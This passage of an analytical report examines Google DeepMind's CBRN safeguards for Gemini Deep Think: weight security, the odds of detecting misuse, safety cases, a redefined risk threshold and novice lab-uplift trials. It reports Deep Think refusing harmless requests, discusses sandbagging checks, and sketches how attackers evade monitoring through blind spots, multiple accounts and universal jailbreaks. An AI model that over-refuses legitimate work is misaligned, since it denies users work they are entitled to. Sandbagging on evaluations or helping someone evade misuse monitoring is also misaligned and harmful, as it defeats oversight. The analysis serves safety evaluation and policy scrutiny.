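None of these safeguards would stop someone who had stolen Deep Think's weights. RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights, based on the kind of attack a system can probably withstand.

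| Level | Attacks the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including crude attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no specific target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

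SL2 mainly means applying good industry practice everywhere. RAND's suggested measures include storing the weights only on servers, logging sensitive access, guarding data centres and having outsiders review security. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) recommends at least SL2 for a model at CBRN Uplift Level 1, on the grounds that low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached that level, and needed to meet SL2 to treat the model as though it had.

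The weakness in this reasoning is that a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them, which would let a low-resourced actor use them. For this reason, Stein-Perlman considers SL3 appropriate for models like Deep Think. Google's warning that a leak could do great damage supports that view, because a leak would give the weights to people who could not have stolen them.

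Google wrote that its security had "already been aligned with RAND SL2" but offered no evidence, though Stein-Perlman found the claim "totally credible". Reaching SL2 would not have been unusual, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. When Google DeepMind refers to a RAND level, it means the level's general principles, not the specific measures RAND lists for it, so alignment with SL2 need not mean that Google had taken all of those measures. However, Google DeepMind notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

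### The argument from many interactions

Google also gave a reason to expect its safeguards to work even if each one often failed. Making a CBRN weapon is complex and takes a long time, and Google DeepMind argued that substantial progress "would require many interactions" with the model, each of which gives the company another chance to notice the attempt.

If Google has a chance *p* of flagging each interaction, and the checks are independent, the chance that it flags none of *n* interactions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it flags at least one is therefore:

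```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If *p* is 0.02 and an attacker needs 150 interactions, Google would miss 98 per cent of the individual interactions but have about a 95 per cent chance of flagging the attacker at least once. Rate limits strengthen the argument by giving reviewers more time. With a limit of ten prompts a day, the 150 interactions would take at least 15 days.

But the calculation assumes that the checks are no more likely to miss an interaction if they missed the previous one. An attacker who finds a disguise that works will probably reuse it. Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers use an approach that Google's checks never recognise. To keep the average at 2 per cent, the checks must flag about 2.9 per cent of the other attackers' interactions.

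| Interactions | Chance of at least one flag, independent checks | Chance with the same average, but 30% of attackers in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 41% |
| 150 | 95% | 69% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 70% |

If the checks are independent, the chance of detection approaches certainty as interactions increase. A blind spot caps that chance at 70 per cent, because the other 30 per cent of attackers could continue indefinitely without raising an alarm.

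The same problem arises when several safeguards check one interaction. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests independently, all three miss only one in 1,000. If half of each safeguard's misses are requests that the other two also miss, about 5 per cent get through, roughly 50 times as many. Shah and colleagues recommend combining detection methods because they have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but note that the research they cite has not quantified the benefit. Google's threat models could be one source of shared misses. If the specialists overlooked a route to an attack, the filters, automated monitoring and human reviewers might all miss it too.

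An attacker may also need far fewer than 150 interactions with Deep Think. They could use search engines and other chatbots for the easier steps and save Deep Think for the hardest ones. A more capable model may also need fewer prompts to give the same help, so the improvement that caused the alert could weaken the argument. With 30 interactions, the chance of a flag is below one half even if the checks are independent.

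Spreading the work over several accounts makes a flag less useful. If an attacker divides 150 interactions equally among five accounts, the chance that Google flags at least one is still 95 per cent. But each account has a 55 per cent chance of not being flagged, so on average two or three would stay open unless Google realised that they belonged to the same person. Five subscriptions at $250 each would cost $1,250 a month, which would deter some people but not a determined attacker with modest savings.

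A flag may also come too late. With a 2 per cent chance each time, the first flag comes at the 50th interaction on average, when the attacker in the example already has a third of the answers. The formula also applies to innocent users. If the automated tier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of a biologist's prompts, a biologist who sends 1,500 in a year has about a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

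The argument is a good reason to monitor usage over time instead of relying only on filters that judge each prompt separately. But to show that the monitoring was sufficient, it would need some estimate of how often the checks succeed, how many interactions an attacker needs, and how much the checks' misses overlap, and Google published none of these.

### What a safety case should contain

A safety case has to connect such estimates to a conclusion about risk. The simplest version that Shah and colleagues describe is an inability case, an argument that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm. Google could not make that argument for Deep Think because its tests had not ruled out that the model had reached the critical level. It needed a control case, an argument that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low even if the model is dangerous.

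Shah and colleagues recommend testing a control case by writing out the argument in detail, identifying the assumptions it depends on, and trying to make them fail. For example, the argument might depend on a classifier recognising questions about a particular bottleneck step. If the red team finds exceptions, the developer must decide whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

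Real attackers may put in more effort than a company's testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or loosened filters. They also recommend keeping the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a complete argument could look like. A hypothetical developer records how long red-teamers take to get the model to answer a representative set of harmful requests. A separate test measures how much time account bans would add. The developer then estimates the risk without the AI system, with an unprotected version and with the protected one, and compares the increase with a limit fixed in advance. After launch, the red-teamers keep searching for weaknesses,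 and the developer must respond before the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

A hypothetical example shows why the time spent on evasion matters. Suppose that a model's answers to 50 difficult questions would save an attacker 100 hours of work. If getting past the safeguards takes three hours per question, the 50 answers take 150 hours, and the attacker would do better without the model. But if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak after 20 hours, the model still saves them 80 hours. If they then post the jailbreak online, other attackers can save almost the full 100 hours until the company fixes the weakness.

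Few companies could have produced such a complete case in August 2025. Shah and colleagues described safety cases for AI as "extremely nascent" and expected early ones to rely heavily on qualitative evidence. They wrote that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The calculation Clymer and colleagues propose also uses expert surveys, and experts' estimates of uplift can be very inaccurate. Google's safety case could have been reasonable for its time without an overall risk figure.

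Google said it based the safety case on the safeguards and the results of red-teaming. The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that also makes release decisions, reviewed the unpublished document before launch, so the public record contains no outside judgement on whether the argument was sound.

| Part of a safety case | What Google disclosed about Deep Think |
|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Specialists identified bottleneck steps; no scenarios |
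| Acceptable risk | No limit stated |
| Blocking | Its purpose; no share of dangerous requests blocked or missed |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Red teams tested it; no results |
| Monitoring | Two tiers; no detection rate or review time |
| Bans | Possible after human review; no test of how easily users return |
| Security of the weights | Aligned with SL2; no supporting evidence |

Without the missing results, a reader cannot tell whether the safeguards stop nearly every attempt or half of them. Google's November report on Gemini 3 Pro described continuing red-teaming of the safeguards but again gave no measured success rate.

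### The cost in refused requests

Google did publish one figure on a drawback of its safety measures. On an automated test of whether a model follows instructions while remaining safe, Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind explained that Deep Think sometimes refuses harmless requests, which the company counts as failures to follow instructions.

The figure does not show that Deep Think refused an extra 10 per cent of all harmless requests, because the test may have used an unusually large share of sensitive prompts and counted other failures to follow instructions. Google did not attribute the decline to the CBRN safeguards. Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on content safety overall, and the extra refusals may have come mostly from stricter training on subjects covered by Google's general safety policies, such as hate speech, sexual content and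 medical advice.

CBRN safeguards could also hinder legitimate users, mainly scientists. Google recommended Deep Think for scientific discovery, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that filters for biological misuse can block many legitimate research questions. Google could have shown whether this happened by separately reporting refusals of harmless chemistry and biology questions. Giving verified researchers wider access might help, but the forum cautions that checking credentials reliably is complicated and can create barriers for legitimate users.

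### Secrecy and the case for publishing more

Google gave no separate reason for withholding the safety case, but it withheld its threat models out of concern about misuse, and that concern applies to parts of the safety case too. A good safety case identifies the assumptions the defences depend on, and an attacker could use it as a list of weaknesses to try. Examples of successful jailbreaks would be even more dangerous, at least until Google had fixed them.

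Publishing summary results carries much less risk, because an attacker does not learn how to get past a filter from knowing that it stops 90 or 99 per cent of a test set. OpenAI had published figures of this kind for ChatGPT agent two weeks before Deep Think's release, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports how often that model answered harmful requests with and without jailbreaks.

Such figures can mislead if the test is too easy. Stein-Perlman doubted xAI's similarly low figures for its earlier Grok 4 because the model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose. A useful disclosure would also describe how the company chose its test requests, how long the red-teamers worked and how much they knew about the safeguards.

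That last detail also affects how useful it is to keep the safeguards secret. Publishing a general description would help attackers little if Google's safeguards held up against red-teamers who knew exactly how they worked. But if the safeguards work only while attackers don't understand them, secrecy is one of the defences, and the safety case should include it as an assumption that could fail.

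Google has another reason to share more, because other companies could match its protection more easily if they knew how strong it was. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would effectively reduce risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Otherwise, as Shah and colleagues point out, an attacker can switch to a less secure system.

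Google could let independent specialists read the full safety case, including the parts too sensitive to publish, and publish their conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive details of capability tests. Version 2 of the framework does not require it. The framework's aim of informing governments covers only "unmitigated" risks, and Google itself decides whether its safeguards have dealt with a risk, so if it wrongly concludes that they have, this provision gives it no reason to tell anyone.

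## September to November 2025: a new definition and the end of the alert

In August 2025, Google DeepMind promised a more detailed study of whether Deep Think had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. On 22 September, 52 days after the alert, it published version 3.0 of the FSF, with a new definition of the level. In November, it reported in a single sentence that Deep Think had not reached the level. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched or beat Deep Think on the biology benchmarks whose results Google described, but did not trigger an alert.

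### The two definitions compared

| | Version 2, February 2025 | Version 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A low-resourced actor | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
| Kind of help | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| Effect of the help | A substantial increase in ability to cause the harm | Additional expected harm |
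| Scale of the harm | A mass casualty event | "Severe scale" |
| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |

Google DeepMind widened the range of attackers its definition covers but still did not specify their resources. The old definition might have excluded a small group with some savings and a rented laboratory, which the new one probably includes. Both definitions exclude state weapons programmes.

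The definition used to concern help with laboratory procedures, but it now concerns reference scenarios, which are particular attacks that Google's specialists have worked out in advance. In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had identified scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and would keep looking for others. It has not published the scenarios. When assessors test against a whole scenario, they have to consider whether the model's help adds up to an attack. However, a dangerous route that nobody has thought of would not count towards the level until someone added it to the set.

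Google also removed the words "significantly" and "substantial". Under the new definition, a small uplift is enough if the added harm is large enough. Whether a model meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on what "severe" means, which Version 3 does not quantify. The term could be broader than "mass casualty event", since a radiological attack might kill few people but leave part of a city unusable for years. Google did not specify whether such damage counts.

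The baseline stayed the same, so Google did not make the test easier to pass by comparing new models with older chatbots.

### How expected harm works

Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For a single type of attack, the harm that a model adds is:

```
attempts × increase in chance of success × deaths per success
```

In this invented example, a model helps with two kinds of attack over a decade:

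| | Poisoning | Contagious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success without AI | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 10% | 0.3% |
| Deaths if an attack succeeds | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Added expected deaths | 50 | 4,000 |

The model raises the poisoner's chance of success by five percentage points and the other attacker's by only 0.2. But the second increase adds 80 times as many expected deaths, because a successful attack would kill far more people. Under the old definition, an assessor might have doubted that someone who still fails 997 times in 1,000 had gained a "substantial increase in ability". The new definition makes the help with contagious disease clearly the more serious finding.

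The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the model raised the chance of a successful disease attack to 0.12 per cent instead of 0.3, the added expected deaths would fall from 4,000 to 400, and experts could hardly tell those two probabilities apart. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It uses them to prioritise scenarios and to roughly estimate how much harm an attacker with the model's help might do.

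The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. For example, "severe" might mean at least 1,000 deaths, and a model might add 400 expected deaths by raising the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. The model would fall short if the added expected harm must itself reach 1,000 deaths, but it would qualify if it only has to raise the chance of an attack that would kill at least that many. Google has not said which reading it uses, or whether its estimates include the number of people likely to attempt an attack. It describes the harm that could follow from "a relevant threat actor being uplifted", which suggests that it assumes an attacker exists.

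The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which use likelihood and severity to define an unacceptable level of risk numerically. It considers risk thresholds more direct but hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Google's new definition includes likelihood and severity but sets no numerical limit. Two assessors could therefore agree on every estimate in the table above and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

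### Whether the new test is stricter

Some of the changes make the level easier for a model to reach, which holds Google to a stricter standard. The definition now covers better-resourced attackers, may cover harms other than mass casualties, and no longer requires the model's help to be significant in itself. A model that only saves time could also qualify in principle, if the time saved let an attacker make more attempts.

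Other changes make the level harder to reach. An assessor must now connect the model's help to real-world harm, and help with a very unlikely attack counts for less. In August, Google DeepMind based the alert on Deep Think having "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages". Under version 3, it would also have to judge how much harm that knowledge was likely to cause.

The wording alone does not show which set of changes matters more, but Google's explanation suggests that it wanted a narrower level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance and safeguards, and that it would continue to apply safeguards before a model reached a critical level. They described lessons from using earlier versions of the framework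 but did not mention the Deep Think alert.

Version 2 required an approved safety case before a model at a critical level reached "general availability", which Google DeepMind defined to exclude releases with significant restrictions on users. Version 3 requires one before any external release of such a model. It also drops the earlier warning that Google's adherence might depend on what other companies did.

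However, version 3 no longer describes the critical levels as conservative, and its passage on response plans omits the option of pausing deployment or development. It also lets Google consider competitors' products when deciding whether its own safeguards are adequate. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is often true of a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

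### The finding on Deep Think

Google wrote in the November report that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google DeepMind published no data with this conclusion. It did not describe the analysis, say when it was finished, or say whether the 15 experts from the August exercise took part. It also did not say what the outside groups, which had only interim results at launch, eventually found.

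It is unclear which definition Google applied. The sentence comes just before a passage that begins "Under the updated FSF", so it probably refers to the old definition, under which the question remained open in August. If Google used the new definition, it answered a somewhat different question.

Google does not appear to have published the analysis since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives CBRN results only for the new model. Flynn and colleagues updated their post in April 2026 but did not discuss the analysis again. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat models, critical levels and outside testing, but none on reassessing Deep Think.

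The conclusion may well be correct. If the safety buffer is wide enough, most alerts should end in a finding of "not met". The mistakes outside testers noticed in Deep Think's answers would also have made it less useful to an amateur. But in August Google had considered the evidence too mixed for a verdict, and readers cannot see what resolved that uncertainty.

Google was more open about its cyberattack alert in the same report. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 new, more realistic challenges from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. Readers can follow that inference even if they disagree with it. For weapons, Google could have reported how many bottleneck steps Deep Think failed to help with, without identifying the steps.

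### Gemini 3 Pro's results

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the critical level for CBRN weapons nor the alert threshold below it.

| Evidence | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (biology research) | Higher than earlier Gemini models | Significantly higher again |
| SecureBio's virology test | Higher than earlier Gemini models | No statistically significant change |
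| Open-ended questions | Some answers potentially actionable | Accurate, but too little detail to act on |
| Google's expert red-teaming | "Substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack | "Minimal uplift" |
| Outside testers | Some actionable detail, some errors (interim) | Mainly time savings; "moderate" misuse potential for radiological and nuclear |
| Alert | Reached | Not reached |

The largest LAB-Bench gain that Google DeepMind singled out was on Cloning Scenarios, where Deep Think had held the previous record. That set has only 33 questions, so the gain is weak evidence of a general improvement in biology. The change in the virology result was not statistically significant, but the test may have been too small to detect a real change.

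The answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate in every domain, but they offered little that was not already on the web and consistently lacked the detail a low- or medium-resourced attacker would need. The uplift Google found was mostly saved time, which it judged too little to add expected harm at a severe scale. Google did not publish an estimate of the time saved.

At each stage of a scenario in the red-teaming exercise, experts tried to get information that would help a specified attacker more than the short internet-only summary for that stage. Google reported results for all four types of weapon. For chemical weapons, its own evidence on earlier models had mostly come from multiple-choice questions.

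For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mainly saved time by collecting and summarising public information. Its answers lacked step-by-step instructions or correct sequences of steps. Those on nuclear weapons were "generally accurate and actionable" but added little to what was on the web.

How reassuring this is depends on who wrote the internet summaries, which Google did not disclose. A specialist knows what to search for and which results to trust. If specialists wrote the summaries, the baseline may have included information that an amateur would never have found, in which case the exercise would have understated the model's uplift. If the summaries were too brief, the exercise would have overstated it.

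Outside testers of chemical and biological risks also found mainly time savings, and only for users with technical training. Those who tested radiological and nuclear risks rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for malicious misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels (minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic). They judged that its answers were not actionable or complete enough to provide significant uplift.

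Google DeepMind called these findings consistent with its own. The conclusions broadly agree, since neither group found significant uplift, but the reasons differ. Google's red-teamers considered the nuclear answers actionable but not new, whereas the outside testers considered the radiological and nuclear answers insufficiently actionable. The two groups may have asked different questions or meant different things by "actionable". The difference matters because a later model could easily supply more detail, which would remove the outside testers' reason for finding little uplift but not Google's.

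Google ran the full set of tests, including the external ones, on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It judged from general capability tests that the final version was not materially different from the earlier one, and ran limited extra CBRN tests on it as a precaution.

### Why a stronger model fell below the alert

Within four months, experts went from finding "substantial uplift" in parts of an attack with Deep Think to finding "minimal uplift" with Gemini 3 Pro, even though the models' scores on knowledge benchmarks stayed level or rose. This change needs an explanation, but it is not an outright contradiction, because the scores were never the main reason for the August alert and Google treats them only as a rough signal.

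Two comparisons would help to find the cause, and Google has published neither:

| | Alert threshold under version 2 | Alert threshold under version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think | Reached | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Not reached |

If Deep Think also fell below the new threshold, the change of test would probably explain most of the difference. If it stayed above, Gemini 3 Pro would have to be less helpful to an attacker in some way the benchmarks did not detect.

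Google's account supports the first possibility. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under the updated framework, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The alert threshold depends on the critical level, so redefining the critical level also moves the threshold. Google had also changed how it weighed the evidence. In August, Deep Think's general capabilities were one of the two main reasons for the alert, but by November Google was putting less weight on "model capability in isolation" and more on the harm likely to result.

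A new threshold cannot explain everything, though, because the experts' finding also changed. Both exercises compared the model with what an attacker could find on the web, so if only the threshold had changed, the November experts should still have found substantial uplift in some parts of an attack, even if Google no longer considered it enough for an alert.

Better evidence could account for that. In August, the experts' estimates of an attacker's chance of success without the model varied. In November, they all had the same written baseline for each stage, which may have shown them that some impressive-looking answers could easily be found by searching. The inclusion of medium-resourced attackers may also have contributed, since people who can already do more on their own may gain less from the same answer. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial of earlier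 models. None of this shows that the August alert was a mistake. Google revised its view on the critical level but has never said that Deep Think was below the old alert threshold.

The models also differ. Deep Think's longer, parallel reasoning might help it connect the stages of an attack, an ability that short benchmark questions would not reveal and that Gemini 3 Pro might lack in its standard form. But Gemini 3 Pro also has an optional Deep Think mode, and Google DeepMind reported that its frontier safety tests in that mode gave results consistent with the original assessment. Google published no separate CBRN results for the mode. If Google DeepMind's statement is accurate, extra thinking time is unlikely to explain the August alert.

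Gemini 3 Pro might also have been sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid being flagged as dangerous. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for this in every domain and found no examples. It inspected transcripts by hand only for its tests of AI research and misalignment, where it found several cases in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. These results give little reason to suspect sandbagging on the CBRN questions, but the checks there were less thorough.

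The evidence points mainly to the new test and the new way of measuring uplift. Google changed both at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Objections to moving the threshold

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a Gemini 2.5 model set off an alert, Google recalibrated, and Gemini 3 no longer set it off. He did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem, and he did not call its release a mistake, but he complained that Google withheld the information others would need to check.

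Google was already treating complete and reliable instructions as important before it changed the level. In the August card, Google DeepMind used the phrase "consistent and verified details" to explain why earlier models had fallen short of the old definition. Mowshowitz was therefore partly wrong in his reading, which suggested that Google had come to regard a model as basically fine unless it could provide such details.

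There are good reasons to revise a threshold after using it. An alert for a model that poses little danger takes up specialists' time, may lead to filters that obstruct honest researchers, and makes people more likely to ignore the next alert. Google revised its cyberattack definition in the same way, replacing the criterion of a tenfold fall in costs with one based on additional expected harm, and Gemini 3 Pro still triggered the cyber alert. That counts against the suspicion that Google chose the new wording simply to avoid alerts.

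Even so, Google had to respond to the alert, rewrote the test less than two months later, and was the only judge of the result. The new test relies more than the old one on estimates that Google itself calls highly uncertain. These facts do not show bad faith, but under such conditions even an honest assessor can drift towards a convenient answer. Google could have removed much of the doubt by reporting both models against both thresholds, or by giving an independent reviewer access to the scenarios. The later review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

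Ending the alert also changed Google's obligations under the framework, which requires a response plan for a model above the threshold but treats the severe risk from a model below it as acceptable without further measures. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although the framework no longer required them, so users may have noticed no difference.

Google DeepMind also said that its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it will label the model accordingly and apply matching safeguards. It had done much the same for Deep Think in August under version 2, which did not spell out such a category.

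Mowshowitz also worried about how Google would notice when the danger became real. He thought Google's verdict depended on the model lacking tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through laboratory work and rarely write down. He accepted that this lack might protect the public for now, but he saw no good plan for detecting when models began to supply such knowledge. He doubted Google's apparent assumption that it would emerge gradually and show up in tests.

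## Laboratory trials: whether model answers help novices

A correct written protocol may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them or recognise unhealthy ones. Test questions and expert reviews assess the text a model produces, but not what an untrained person could do with it. A randomised trial can measure that by giving only some novices access to a model and comparing what the two groups achieve in the laboratory.

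In November 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level, relying partly on preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Some novices in the trial could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. Google did not publish any of the results. Google DeepMind acknowledged that how far model tests reflect real-world risk is "an open question".

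### The Panoplia trial and the published study

The full results almost certainly appeared three months later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial run by the non-profit Active Site. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and whose staff helped with the trial, says Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories. Hong and colleagues keep their trial plans on Panoplia's website, list the forum as a funder, and thank Google DeepMind staff for help with the design and operations. The models and the control group also match Google's description.

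The Frontier Model Forum announced the study in *Latest from the FMF* and said that independent biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. That may be why Google gave no figures in November.

The forum represents AI companies, including Google, so some of the money came from firms with an interest in the outcome. The forum and another funder, the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they knew which group each participant was in. This made it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

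### What the novices did

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants took a four-hour course on using language models, and the researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models.

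The second group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3, all without safety classifiers. Gemini 2.5 generated about a third of the models' text. The researchers blocked the control group from using all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. These conditions closely match the baseline in Google's framework, which excludes generative AI.

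Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

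The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Five people in the internet-only group and four in the group with models succeeded at all three. The table combines the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the ratios from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

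| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

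None of these differences was statistically significant, but some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

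They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate. The steps are not independent, which weakens this evidence. Anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few successful people can raise the figures for every step of a task.

### Why the result does not prove that models had no effect

The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold increase, but not against a doubling.

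The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect such a difference reliably. With five successes in the internet-only group, the other group would have needed 13 for a significant result. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By the same type of calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 350 people per group.

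Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that language models help at least slightly at about 86 per cent. However, they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

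### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

The trial gives some support to the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some tacit skills may be easier to learn alone than experts assume.

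The problem was different in DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right fragments and materials. A model could in principle do this from text alone, but the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants' conversations with the models. The analysis, by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that newer models gave more accurate advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

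Why the novices failed affects how long the barrier will last. Better text might help them little if they mainly lacked manual skill, but if they failed because the text was wrong, each more accurate model could remove part of the obstacle. Nobody in the trial used the 2026 models, so better advice is not yet evidence that more novices would succeed.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The amount of use, however, does not seem to explain the result, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

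### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked at a computer. Their study had eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test that novices took with and without models, and some sets allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with models or without. The available models included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

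Novices' average accuracy across all the tasks rose from about 5 per cent without models to more than 17 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken.

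Novices without models scored 58 per cent on the remaining set, a long virology design task, and those with models scored 53 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper describing the method, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the information themselves. If so, the models' large benefit on other tasks may have come partly from finding the right source.

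The two studies measured different things, so their results do not conflict. A novice can choose a much better answer with a model's help and still fail to carry out the procedure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered only digital tasks and call the effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question.

They also found that about 90 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The figure is worrying for companies that rely on those safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often the models refused dangerous requests.

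### What the laboratory trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so their trial cannot show how much models help trained scientists. This gap matters because Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time for technically trained users. A trained person may also be better at spotting the wrong advice that held novices back.

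The trial also does not measure the effect of Deep Think. Google released that model during the trial's sixth week, but Hong and colleagues list only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as models they added after the start. Gemini 3 Pro and every 2026 model came out after the trial ended.

The average result may also be a poor guide to the most capable novices. In the internet-only group, 6.6 per cent of participants completed all three core tasks. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, only about 1 per cent would have done so. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but accounting for that rule raises the expected figure only to about 2 per cent. The same people tended to succeed repeatedly, and an attack might need only one such person. The trial was far too small to measure how much models help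 such people.

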